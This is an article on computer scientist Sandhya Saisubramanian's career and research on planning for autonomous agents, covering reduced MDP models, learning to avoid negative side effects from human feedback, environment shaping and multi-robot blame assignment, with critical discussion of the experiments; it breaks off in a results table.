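# Sandhya Saisubramanian: career and research on safe autonomous systems

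## Doctoral training at UMass Amherst and the move to Oregon State

Sandhya Saisubramanian is a computer scientist who studies how robots and other autonomous agents (machines or programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal) can avoid harm that their designers did not foresee. She is an assistant professor in the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at Oregon State University, in Corvallis. Her staff profile there lists her fields as automated planning (computing a course of action from a model of the world), reinforcement learning (in which an agent improves its behavior by trial and error) and AI safety. She received her doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2021 and won a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty, in 2026.

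### Traffic patrols and ambulances in Singapore

Saisubramanian began publishing before her doctorate, with two papers that list her affiliation as Singapore Management University. In the first, from 2014, Matthew Brown, Saisubramanian, Pradeep Varakantham and Milind Tambe presented *STREETS*, a program for scheduling police traffic patrols. Brown and Tambe were at the University of Southern California, and Varakantham was also at Singapore Management University. The four built the program with Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, and the Singapore Police Force was evaluating it when the paper appeared.

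The paper treats patrolling as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The police commit to a randomized patrol, and drivers learn over time how likely they are to meet a patrol on a given road. The higher that chance, the more often they obey the law. Because congestion makes travel times unpredictable, the team planned the patrols with a Markov decision process (MDP). Nearly all of Saisubramanian's later work is also based on MDPs.

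Police record violations only where they patrol, so a schedule based on the records alone would keep sending officers to the same roads. The team therefore added a parameter, β, that forces some patrolling everywhere. If two roads lead out of an intersection and β is 0.2, each road must receive at least 10% of the patrols that pass through the intersection.

In the second paper, *Risk based Optimization for Improving Emergency Medical Systems*, Saisubramanian, Varakantham and Lau (2015) chose how many ambulances to station at each base. Many cities judge their ambulance services by standards such as a rule that no more than 10% of calls may wait longer than eight minutes. The three optimized for that kind of standard directly, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tried to shorten the average response time. They computed the placement from one set of emergency requests and simulated dispatch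 on another, using a year of requests from each of two Asian cities. They report response times at least a few minutes shorter than under existing practice.

### Zilberstein's lab and the basic model

At UMass Amherst, Saisubramanian worked with Shlomo Zilberstein, who chaired her doctoral committee. Zilberstein joined the university in 1993 and directs its Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab. The "resources" are mainly time and computing power. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile, *Shlomo Zilberstein*, Zilberstein studies what counts as rational behavior for an agent when finding the optimal decision is infeasible. His first paper with Saisubramanian, on charging electric vehicles, dates from 2017.

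A recurring example in Saisubramanian's work, a robot that must push a box across a room with a rug in it, illustrates the lab's basic tools. An MDP describes this task in four parts. The states are the situations that can arise, here the positions of the robot and the box. The actions are the moves the robot can make. A wheel may slip, so transition probabilities give the chance that a move leads to each possible next state. A reward scores each action, though designers can instead write it as a cost to minimize. A policy tells the robot which action to take in every state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

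Suppose a robot has to deliver a box, and the straight path over a rug takes ten moves while the path around it takes fourteen. If every move counts equally and the designer left the rug out of the robot's model, the best policy is to go straight across. The robot delivers the box but dirties the rug. It acted correctly according to its model, but the model was incomplete. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar call the dirty rug a negative side effect, meaning an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones.

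More effort would not fully prevent designers from leaving such things out. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects are hard to anticipate, that people use systems in places that differ from where they were tested, and that users' preferences vary, so some owners may not mind a dirty rug. In a later summary of her research, *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*, Saisubramanian (2023) separates two kinds of gap in a model. Designers typically know when a model lacks information that the task requires. They typically do not know when it lacks a detail that makes no difference to the task, like the rug, and this second kind of gap is harder to detect because the robot succeeds at its job.

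### Reduced models and optimistic plans

Her doctoral research began with models that are incomplete on purpose. To find the best policy, a planner works out the expected cost of reaching the goal from each state. For an action *a* in a state *s*, that cost is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

C is the immediate cost of the action, T is the probability that it leads to state s′, and V is the expected remaining cost from s′. The sum runs over every possible outcome. Each calculation is trivial, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe the world. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million states.

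A reduced model saves time by dropping outcomes from the sum. The most drastic version, determinization, keeps a single outcome for each action, often the most likely one, and treats it as certain. If something happens that the plan left out, the agent stops and plans again from its current state. Pineda and Zilberstein recount in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* that interest in the approach grew after determinization did surprisingly well in the first international competition for probabilistic planners.

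The outcomes omitted from a reduced model may be the ones that matter most. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a sidewalk next to a street. The robot slides into the street with probability 0.1 when moving fast and 0.02 when moving slowly. Invented costs can show the effect of dropping the slide from the model. If a fast move costs 1 and a slow move 2, and the rest of the trip costs 9 from the next stretch of sidewalk but 50 from the street, then the fast move has an expected total cost of 1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 50 = 14.1 and the slow one 2 + 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 50 = 11.82, so the robot should go slowly. Without the slide, the totals are 10 and 11, and the fast move looks better because the reduced model understates its cost by five times as much.

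*Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models* (2018), by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy, describes two remedies. One keeps the simple model and corrects its action costs. In the sidewalk example, raising the cost of a fast move from 1 to 5.1 and of a slow move from 2 to 2.82 restores the true totals, so the model leads to the right choice. But calculating the exact correction requires solving the full problem, which the reduced model was meant to avoid. The team therefore solved small sample problems exactly, learned from them how features of a state affect the correction, and applied the result to the large problem.

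The other remedy, the portfolio in the paper's title, varies the model's level of detail from place to place. A robot can plan with a crude model in an open part of a building but may need the full model in a narrow corridor. In the simplest form, a "0/1 reduced model", the planner considers either one outcome of an action or all of them, depending on the state.

Saisubramanian built her thesis proposal around this idea. *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* (2019), which she presented in the AAAI doctoral consortium, proposes a framework for balancing a model's simplicity against its awareness of risk while keeping the computation manageable. She defines a risk-aware model as one that accounts fully for a known set of risks, so the proposal is limited to risks that someone has already listed.

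### An experiment with selective detail

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the idea in a 2019 workshop paper. They measured harm by counting how often an agent had to stop and replan in a state where stopping is unsafe, such as the middle of the street. The designer supplies features that identify these risky states. The program then takes short random walks through the problem, solves the small problems that result, and estimates how likely the agent is to reach a risky state from each point. The planner considers every outcome where the estimate is 0.25 or more, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. The extra detail has to go into the states that lead to danger, because a better model of the street comes too late to keep the robot out of it.

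Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared this 0/1 model with plain determinization and with a model that keeps two outcomes per action, using three simulated domains. In the first, a parked electric car buys and sells power, and the risk is that its owner leaves before the battery reaches the required charge. They picked 25 representative cases from four months of charging records from an American university campus and ran them under four reward functions. The other two domains were standard test problems, a racetrack and a sailing task, with six instances each. They averaged all results over 100 trials. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest average in each domain.

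| Domain and measure | Likeliest outcome only | Two outcomes | 0/1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging: unsafe replans | 11.9–19.9 | 6.6–12.1 | 0 |
| Car charging: cost above optimum | 28–39% | 27–48% | 5–11% |
| Car charging: planning time saved | 31–56% | 16–29% | 21–46% |
| Racetrack: unsafe replans | 20.8–28.0 | 0–16.3 | 0–17.0 |
| Racetrack: cost above optimum | 9–58% | 6–30% | 0.3–17% |
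| Racetrack: planning time saved | 94–100% | 34–99% | 92–100% |
| Sailing: unsafe replans | 9.6–52.9 | 11.6–33.2 | 0–13.3 |
| Sailing: cost above optimum | 39–88% | 13–80% | 2–7% |
| Sailing: planning time saved | 76–100% | 40–90% | 72–97% |

The gain over determinization is large and consistent. The 0/1 model had the fewest unsafe replans, or tied for the fewest, in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The two-outcome model did better on two racetracks, clearly so on one of them (11.6 against 17.0). Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write that their method does not significantly reduce the savings in planning time. That fits the racetrack and most of the sailing results better than the car results, where the 0/1 model's savings were between 7 and 14 percentage points lower than determinization's. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for eliminating the unsafe replans.

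### From known risks to unforeseen ones

Her later subject also first appears in the workshop paper. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein took the phrase "negative side effects" from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and applied it to a fairly technical problem in planning. They sorted side effects by four properties: whether they are reversible, how severe they are, whether the agent can avoid them and whether it can observe them. The later article with Ece Kamar, a researcher at Microsoft, keeps all four and adds three.

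The source of the harm changed between the two papers. The designer of the sidewalk robot knows about the slide and omits it to save time, so the solution is to restore it where it matters. The rug was left out because nobody thought of it, so the designer would not know to restore it. The 2019 experiment depended on a designer who could describe the risky states. The next steps named in that work were to identify risks automatically and to distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones. Her papers with Kamar address how an agent that lacks this knowledge can acquire it.

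During her doctorate, she also published papers on ridesharing that respects passengers' social preferences, sorting data into clusters that people can interpret, and compiling circuits for quantum computers, according to the publication list of her group at Oregon State University. The list also includes a second 2019 paper with Zilberstein on choosing outcomes adaptively, which they presented at IROS, a robotics conference.

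### Dissertation and appointment

Saisubramanian defended her dissertation, "Reliable Decision Making with Imprecise Models", over Zoom on September 20, 2021, according to the notice in UMass Amherst's *Doctoral Oral Exams for Sept. 20–24*. The dissertation's title covers both halves of her doctoral work, on models that designers simplify deliberately and on models that are incomplete without their knowledge. She presented the underlying argument that autumn in a talk at Oregon State. According to the abstract, which the university circulated in *Tech Talk Tuesday*, imprecise models are one cause of unreliable behavior, and no amount of design effort or test data will generally yield a perfect description of an open world, a setting too varied for designers to model completely in advance. If that is right, better models help, but agents also need ways to act reliably with flawed ones.

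She moved to Oregon State within a few months of her defense. In February 2021, the slides for another talk, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, still listed her at UMass Amherst. Oregon State's page for the autumn talk, *In Pursuit of Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*, lists her as an incoming assistant professor who "officially starts" in December 2021. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein submitted the journal article *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that same month, and the published version gives her Oregon State address, which fits the start date. This is weaker evidence than the talk page, since the article wasn't published until May 2022 and she could have updated the address in between.

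## The papers with Ece Kamar on learning to avoid side effects

An agent that does not know which of its actions cause harm must learn this from people or from experience. Saisubramanian studied this problem with Zilberstein and with Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research, who had already published on blind spots in AI systems. Kamar received her doctorate in computer science from Harvard in 2010 and studies how people and machines can work together, according to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*. She now directs AI Frontiers, a Microsoft Research lab.

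The collaboration led to three main publications. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) showed how an agent can learn about side effects after people start using it. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at IJCAI, a large international AI conference that accepted 704 of 5,680 submissions that year (Bessiere, 2020, *Proceedings of the Twenty-Ninth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, IJCAI 2020*). The same three researchers also wrote a survey of the field for *AI Magazine* and the 2022 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The journal article gives the fullest account of the learning method and adds a second method, environment shaping. According to its acknowledgments, the work dates from Saisubramanian's student years at UMass Amherst.

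### Ranking the task above the harm

In a short conference paper from May 2020, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed handling newly discovered side effects by adding a penalty function and leaving the agent's model of the task unchanged. They argued that the obvious alternative, correcting the model, would force designers to test the whole system again after every discovery. In their method, the agent collects feedback on which actions do harm and uses it to predict a penalty for each action in each state, including states that nobody commented on. It then plans again with two objectives, doing the task and keeping the penalty low.

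The two objectives have a lexicographic ordering, with the task first. This is a strict ranking like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib had developed the framework in Zilberstein's lab, in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, for problems such as balancing a driver's travel time against the effort of driving.

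A more common approach is to multiply the penalty by a weight and subtract it from the task reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues decided against this partly because the two quantities may have different units, such as the minutes it takes to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. A weight also takes trial and error to set, and it may not guarantee how well the agent does its task. Later theory gives the ranked approach some support. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identified a condition under which no single reward number can represent a person's preferences in an MDP.

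A strict ranking would achieve very little, because the plans that are best for the task may all cause harm. The method therefore includes slack, written δ, which is the most the agent may lose on the task in order to do less harm. If each move in the rug example takes a minute, the straight route takes 10 minutes and the clean detour takes 14. With a slack of 4 minutes, the robot goes around. If the user allows only 3, the detour is too long, and the robot picks the least harmful route that takes at most 13 minutes. That might be a 12-minute route that clips one corner of the rug, but if no such route exists, the robot drives straight across as before.

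To find how much slack a task needs, the planner solves it twice, once normally and once with every harmful action disabled. The difference between the two results, here 14 − 10 = 4, is the smallest slack that avoids all harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove this for cases where the harmful actions are known and the planner finds exact solutions. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, for example because the rug covers the whole floor, the user has to choose the slack.

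The smallest slack that avoids all harm isn't always the best choice. The article describes a case in which an agent avoids all harm by giving up half of its expected task reward, while giving up a quarter would leave an expected penalty of only three units. Many users might prefer to give up a quarter, but the procedure does not compare the lost reward with the remaining penalty.

### The limit on each decision

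The planner also has to turn the overall slack into a rule for single decisions. In each state *s*, it restricts the agent to the actions

A₂(s) = {a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ}

Q₁(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect on its task if it takes action *a* now and acts optimally afterwards, and the maximum runs over all available actions *a′*. The left side is therefore the loss from choosing *a* instead of the best action. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent may take any action whose loss on the task is at most a small fixed share of the slack, and it looks for the plan with the lowest penalty that uses only those actions. Even if it loses the full (1 − γ)δ at every step, its discounted losses add up to (1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ, so its total loss never exceeds the slack.

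This guarantee can make the rule too strict to be useful. With γ at 0.95, the value in the team's experiments, and a slack of 4 minutes, the robot may lose only 0.2 minutes at any one decision. If the two routes split at a single junction, choosing the detour there loses about 2.2 minutes at once, even after discounting. The rule would then forbid the detour that the slack is meant to allow.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of the framework in general. They write that slacks small enough to come with a proof are usually too tight to express what users want. They also cite earlier work suggesting that planners can ignore the bound and still get useful results, though without the guarantee. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that their agents did avoid harm with γ at 0.95, so their planner may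 have applied the slack differently from the formula, though their article does not discuss this.

### What the agent can learn from each kind of feedback

The team compared several ways for an agent to learn what counts as harm.

| Feedback | How it works | What the agent can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The agent picks actions at random and asks for the exact penalty | Little, but people can rarely give exact penalties |
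| Strict approval | A person rejects every harmful action in a random selection | The difference between mild and severe harm |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only the severely harmful actions | All mild harm |
| Corrections | A person watches the agent, stops it at a harmful action and names a better one | Other acceptable actions, because it treats all but the named one as harmful |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the task, and the agent assumes harm wherever its own plan differs | Harm in places the person never went |
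| Exploration | The agent tries random actions and receives the penalties, preferably in a simulator | Harm far from its usual route |

The agent learns the size of a penalty only from random queries and exploration. With the other forms of feedback, it assigns the same fixed penalty to everything it believes is harmful. In the experiments this was the largest penalty in the problem, so under strict approval a mild splash counted as much as a severe one.

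The forms also differ in where the agent gathers information. Random queries and approval cover the whole range of states fairly evenly, while the other forms produce clusters of related examples. Exploration was the most concentrated, since the agent mostly stayed close to the route it would have taken anyway. The authors found that this was often enough, because the agent needs those states for its task.

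### Experiments with boxes and puddles

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, using five versions of each on a 15-by-15 grid. In the first, a robot pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible. The penalty is 10 for pushing it over one type of surface, 5 for another and zero for the rest. In the second, a car crosses a grid with puddles. Each fast move adds 1 to a total the car tries to minimize, and each slow move adds 2. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise.

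They averaged the results over 100 trials and compared them with three baselines. The first was an agent with perfect knowledge of the harm, which gives the lowest penalty that could be expected. The second received no feedback and followed its original plan. The third used a weighted penalty adapted from work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues.

Corrections needed the fewest samples when the agent could avoid the harm. Random queries and strict approval cut the penalty substantially after 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not reliably help. The three exploration settings, in which the agent tried a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, performed about equally well.

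The authors also built box-pushing problems in which every route to the goal did some damage. The driving task has no such cases, since the car can always slow down. They set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost because the computed slack had usually stayed within that range in the other problems. Strict approval now performed worse, because the agent had to choose the milder harm and strict approval does not indicate which harm is milder. Most of the other forms performed about as they had before, and demonstrations now did about as well as they did.

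The team also tested agents on the avoidable problems with 40% to 100% of the computed slack. The penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the cost of the task itself hardly changed.

These results are encouraging, but the problems were easy to learn. The box-pushing agent predicted harm from two features, whether it was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on, for six combinations in all. The driving agent had three features with two values each, or eight combinations. An agent can learn a table of that size from few examples, but a household robot with a camera would face a much harder problem. The article also reports no human participants in these tests, some of which used 7,000 queries, and it leaves handling mistaken feedback to future work.

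Saisubramanian and her coauthors found a more serious limit in a follow-up. They removed the surface type from the box-pushing agent's description of the world, and the puddles and pedestrians from the driving agent's, because neither agent needs them for its task. Learning suffered in both cases. A robot that cannot tell rug from bare floor gets feedback that the same action is harmful one moment and fine the next, and more feedback cannot resolve the contradiction. This limit matters because the designer in the original example left the rug out of the model. The method works if the robot can perceive the rug and only lacks the knowledge that dirtying it is bad.

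### Changing the surroundings instead

Environment shaping, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein introduced in a 2021 paper, avoids this difficulty because the agent does not have to learn anything about harm. Instead, a person makes small changes to the surroundings, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite Amazon, which improved its warehouse robots' performance by covering skylights to reduce glare and redirecting the air conditioning. Shaping can also remove harm that the agent could not have avoided and harm that depends on a whole sequence of actions. The feedback method can handle the second kind only if the penalty breaks down into separate amounts for each action.

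The algorithm alternates between the agent and a "designer", normally the user. The agent plans its task and shows the designer some sample runs. From these the designer works out what the agent will do and how much harm will result. If the harm exceeds the designer's tolerance, the designer considers a list of possible changes and picks the one with the highest value of

reduction in penalty − cost of the change

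The agent then plans again in the changed environment. If it can no longer finish the task within its slack, or the change does not reduce the harm, the designer undoes the change and tries another. The process stops when the harm is tolerable, no changes are left to try, or leaving the environment as it is would be the best option.

In the article's box-pushing test, removing a rug costs 0.4 per unit of area and covering it costs 0.2. If the robot's route over a rug of 10 units brings a total penalty of 20, removing the rug has a net benefit of 20 − 4 = 16 and covering it has a net benefit of 20 − 2 = 18, so the designer covers it. Neither change affects the robot's route. The authors call such a change "policy-preserving", and it guarantees that the robot can do its task exactly as well as before. In general, the algorithm guarantees that shaping will not increase the harm or prevent the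 task, but not that it will reduce the harm to a level the designer tolerates.

For the box-pushing test, the authors offered 24 possible changes, added a vase that the robot could knock over, and allowed no slack. After seeing at most five sample runs, the designer found a change that eliminated the harm. A variant that considered only three suitably different changes did about as well and halved the number of changes the agent had to try.

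The other test was a driving task on a 25-by-15 grid with potholes. The designer could lower speed limits or fill holes, and the car had a slack of 25%. Searching through every change eliminated the harm after ten sample runs, while a search limited to four changes only reduced it.

A feedback-based agent failed in both tests, but it could not perceive the features that caused the harm in either one, and in box-pushing it also had no slack. The comparison therefore shows that shaping has an advantage under these conditions, not that it is better overall. Shaping requires a user who controls the environment and has the skill to change it, and a list of possible changes supplied in advance. The authors also assume that a single agent repeats the same task, since a permanent change could interfere with other tasks or other robots.

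### Mild harm and the choice of priorities

The most questionable feature of the feedback method is that it ranks the agent's task above avoiding side effects. The agent will do harm, however bad, whenever avoiding it would reduce its task performance by more than the slack allows. The authors reply that they target side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and that the ranking may have to change where safety is at stake. That restriction is reasonable for dirty rugs and splashed water, but it fits less well with the premise that designers cannot foresee side effects, because somebody has to judge in advance that the unforeseen ones will be mild. A user who notices something worse can increase the slack, but only after it has happened or shown up in a simulator.

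The amount of supervision required is a more practical problem. The agent learned fastest from corrections, but these require a person to watch it constantly, which the authors concede may be infeasible in many settings. Demonstrations require much less effort from people, but the agent learned less from them. The article proposes combining several forms of feedback as future work, and Saisubramanian's group later pursued this idea in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

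### The alternative of penalizing change

Other researchers have tried to avoid side effects without feedback about specific harms. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the usual approach, which is to measure how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened had it done nothing, and subtract a multiple of that distance from its reward. Krakovna's "relative reachability" measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach, so it penalizes breaking a vase because no later action can restore it. Alexander Turner's "attainable utility preservation" instead measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding the agent for keeping possible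 future tasks achievable.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons for not using these methods. Penalizing all change may also penalize good changes, and the results depend heavily on the choice of baseline and distance measure. They also say the methods assume that side effects can be avoided and that something is known in advance about their causes, and do not limit how much worse the agent may do at its task. A table in the article compares eight approaches on four properties, and only their own has all four. But they chose properties that match the aims of their method. A column for whether a method works without anyone labeling the harm would have favored Krakovna and Turner, whose methods could in principle prevent damage, such as a broken vase, that nobody had told the agent to avoid.

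The experimental comparison has a similar weakness. Krakovna's method rests on assumptions that do not hold in the team's setting, so the team replaced her measure of change with the penalties their agent had learned from random queries. This version performed poorly, though with a perfect model of the harm it sometimes came close to the agent with perfect knowledge. The result is better evidence about how to weight a learned penalty than about whether measuring change is a good idea.

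Independent reviewers have also found problems with the baseline methods. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method should offer safety guarantees before an agent first acts in the real world, but that relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks all need a learning period first. They mention human feedback and environment shaping without analyzing them, though they expect that no existing method meets all their requirements. Their objection to a learning period also applies to Saisubramanian's feedback method, since its agent starts with no knowledge of the harm. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that impact measures work only in relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world.

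*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which appeared after the article, extends Turner's method of penalizing change. It replaces the fixed weight on the penalty with one that adjusts as the agent operates, which yields formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Slack instead limits how much the agent can lose on its task, without limiting the amount of harm.

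## The research group at Oregon State

Saisubramanian leads the Intelligent and Reliable Autonomous Systems (IRAS) group at Oregon State. The group's home page lists four themes: building safe and reliable systems for the open world, transferring what agents learn in simulation to reality, designing AI around human preferences and shortcomings, and planning under uncertainty. Saisubramanian also belongs to the university's Collaborative Robotics and Intelligent Systems (CoRIS) Institute.

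The IRAS member page lists four doctoral students. Yashwanthi Anand, in computer science, has published mainly on learning from human feedback. Pulkit Rustagi, in robotics, works on teams of robots and competing objectives, and William Solow, in artificial intelligence, works on agriculture. The fourth, Jeffrey Jewett, is in computer science.

In her 2023 summary, Saisubramanian divided the group's research into three directions: learning reward functions that match what people want, avoiding negative side effects, and restoring safety when a deployed system runs into problems. The last relies on metareasoning, in which one process monitors another and decides when to intervene. Most of the group's later papers on side effects change one step of the earlier method: gathering feedback, predicting harm or planning around it.

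### Harm that depends on a sequence of actions

The papers with Kamar penalize each action separately. This works for a Markovian side effect such as a splash, but some harm depends on what the agent did earlier. A robot that drives through a puddle and then over a rug leaves a muddy track, though doing either alone would cause no harm.

In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore rate the severity of the agent's whole trajectory, its sequence of states and actions. From rated examples, they learn a finite state controller, which keeps track of the past by switching between a few internal states. For the muddy track, two states would be enough, one for dry wheels and one for wet. The agent then plans with a constrained MDP, which optimizes one quantity while keeping another within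 a limit. In the team's tests, this reduced both Markovian and non-Markovian side effects.

Designers could instead add "wet wheels" to the robot's description of the world. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, argues against this because changing the description may introduce new risks and require extensive data collection. Its method uses neural networks, which handle larger problems and continuous movements.

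### Dividing the blame among robots

Several robots can also do harm together that none would do alone. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor causes little trouble, but several at once can block human workers. Rustagi and Saisubramanian address this problem in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), which appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025.

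Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that each robot's movements and task rewards depend only on its own actions. Without side effects, the team's problem splits into a separate MDP for each robot, which is far easier than planning for all of them at once. A joint penalty for blocking the corridor makes these problems depend on one another again, because no robot can determine how much of the penalty it caused. Saisubramanian and other colleagues had earlier tried having the robots coordinate their choices, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian write that this does not scale to large problems.

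In the new method, each robot first plans its task and ignores side effects. A central monitor computes the penalty for the combined plans. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, an algorithm called RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors) divides it among the robots. Each robot then plans again, treating its share of the penalty as a second objective ranked below its task.

To set the shares, RECON estimates how much lower the penalty could have been if one robot had differed and everything else had stayed the same. It varies only features that affect the harm and that the robot controls, such as the size of its shelf. For robot *i* in joint state *s*, the calculation is

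bᵢ(s) = ½ [R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

Bᵢ(s) = R(s) × bᵢ(s) / Σ bⱼ(s)

R(s) is the joint penalty, R* is the largest possible joint penalty, and the minimum is taken over the alternatives s′ available to that robot. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and Bᵢ is the robot's share of the penalty.

Suppose two robots are in the corridor, one with a large shelf and one with a small shelf, and their joint penalty is 6 out of a possible 10. The penalty would be 2 if both shelves were small and 10 if both were large. For the robot with the large shelf, b is ½ (10 + 6 − 2) = 7. For the robot with the small shelf, b is ½ (10 + 6 − 10) = 3. The first robot therefore receives 4.2 of the 6 points and the second receives 1.8. The robot with the small shelf gets a smaller penalty, but it is still penalized even though it had no better option.

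These shares cover only the situations in the original plans, and robots that change their routes may cause harm in situations that RECON has not scored. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model on the shares to predict penalties in other situations. In one version, they also train it on the alternative situations from RECON's analysis.

They tested the method in three simulated domains, with five layouts of each.

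| Domain | Task | Joint harm | Minutes to solve with 100 robots: RECON alone / most elaborate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salp | Underwater robots collect chemical samples | Residue from several robots damages coral | 4.0 / 5.7 |
| Overcooked | Robots make soup and clean a kitchen | Ingredients come too close to garbage bins | 205.1 / 288 |
| Warehouse | Robots carry shelves to a counter and back | Large shelves block narrow corridors | 12.4 / 19.0 |

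In tests with 25 robots, the authors varied how many planned again, starting with those that had received the most blame. The penalty fell considerably even though most of the robots kept their original plans. In further tests, half the robots planned again, and RECON and its variants outperformed two adapted baselines across different team sizes. The "difference reward" is a standard way to measure an individual's contribution to a joint result. The "considerate reward" makes each robot weigh its effect on others along with its own task. The considerate reward was faster than RECON in all three domains. Some harm remained even when every robot planned again, because the task took priority over avoiding harm.

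Two TurtleBots, small wheeled research robots, were also tested on a layout where some harm was inevitable. The average rate of harmful encounters was 40.3% when the robots ignored side effects, 38.9% with the difference reward, 46.8% with the considerate reward and 10.3% with the most elaborate version of RECON.

That is a large improvement, although two robots are a small test of a method meant for large teams. A more serious restriction is that the monitor must already have information, from its designers or from human feedback, about how harmful each joint situation is. RECON only distributes this information among the robots. The method also excludes tasks that robots have to do together, such as carrying a shelf, which the paper leaves to future work.

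### Priorities that change with context

The papers with Kamar always rank the task above avoiding harm. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the ranking depend on the agent's situation. In the paper's example, a car's first priority is travel time on a highway, pedestrian safety on busy city streets, and avoiding uneven surfaces in a construction zone. The designer also ranks the contexts to determine which one applies when they overlap, as on a city street under construction.

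The planner computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere. It then assembles a single policy by taking the action for each state from the policy of the context that governs it. Actions from different policies may conflict. If the highway policy sends the car east across a boundary and the city policy sends it back west, the car will go back and forth forever.

To find such loops, a checking algorithm assigns the goal a value of 1 and works backward through the combined policy. Any state whose value stays at 0 has no route to the goal. A repair algorithm then replans for the lowest-priority context involved and those ranked below it, keeping the actions in higher-priority contexts fixed. If the problem persists, it includes the next context up and tries again. According to the paper's proof, this yields a policy that can reach the goal from every state, if such a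 policy exists.

In simulations of underwater sampling, a warehouse and a taxi, the agent reached its goal in every trial. Without the repair step, it reached the goal in 83% to 95% of trials, and a TurtleBot in a physical version of the warehouse failed to reach it. When the agent had to infer the contexts from ten expert demonstrations, its success rate fell to 97% in the sampling domain, 96% in the warehouse and 63% in the taxi domain, where results varied widely.

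This partly answers the objection that ranking the task first can permit serious harm. Designers of a sampling robot can rank protecting coral above delivery wherever there is coral, but they have to know about it beforehand. Rustagi and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing which objective comes first has ethical implications.

### Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

Saisubramanian's earlier experiments compared types of feedback one at a time. She and Anand then developed a way for a robot to choose among these types as it learns. They presented it first in a 2024 workshop paper and later, with three more colleagues, in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, which *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* published in early 2026.

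The robot groups together states with similar features and asks more questions in the groups where its predictions have been most wrong. It then picks the type of feedback *f* with the highest value of

p(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / n(f))

Here p is the probability that the person will respond, and C is the effort the response takes. V measures the mismatch between the person's answers and the robot's predictions after it last learned from that type. The second term favors types the robot has rarely used, with t counting the rounds so far and n the times it has received that type. The paper describes V as information gain to be maximized, but the published formula divides by V, so a smaller V raises the score.

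This time the team tested the method with 30 participants, aged 18 to 72, who trained a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting fragile objects. Each participant tried four strategies, including an earlier method by Ghosal and colleagues that accounts for how reliably a person gives each type of feedback.

| Strategy | Average penalty | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
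|---|---|---|---|
| Robot chooses states and feedback type | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Random states, robot chooses feedback type | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |
| Robot chooses states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
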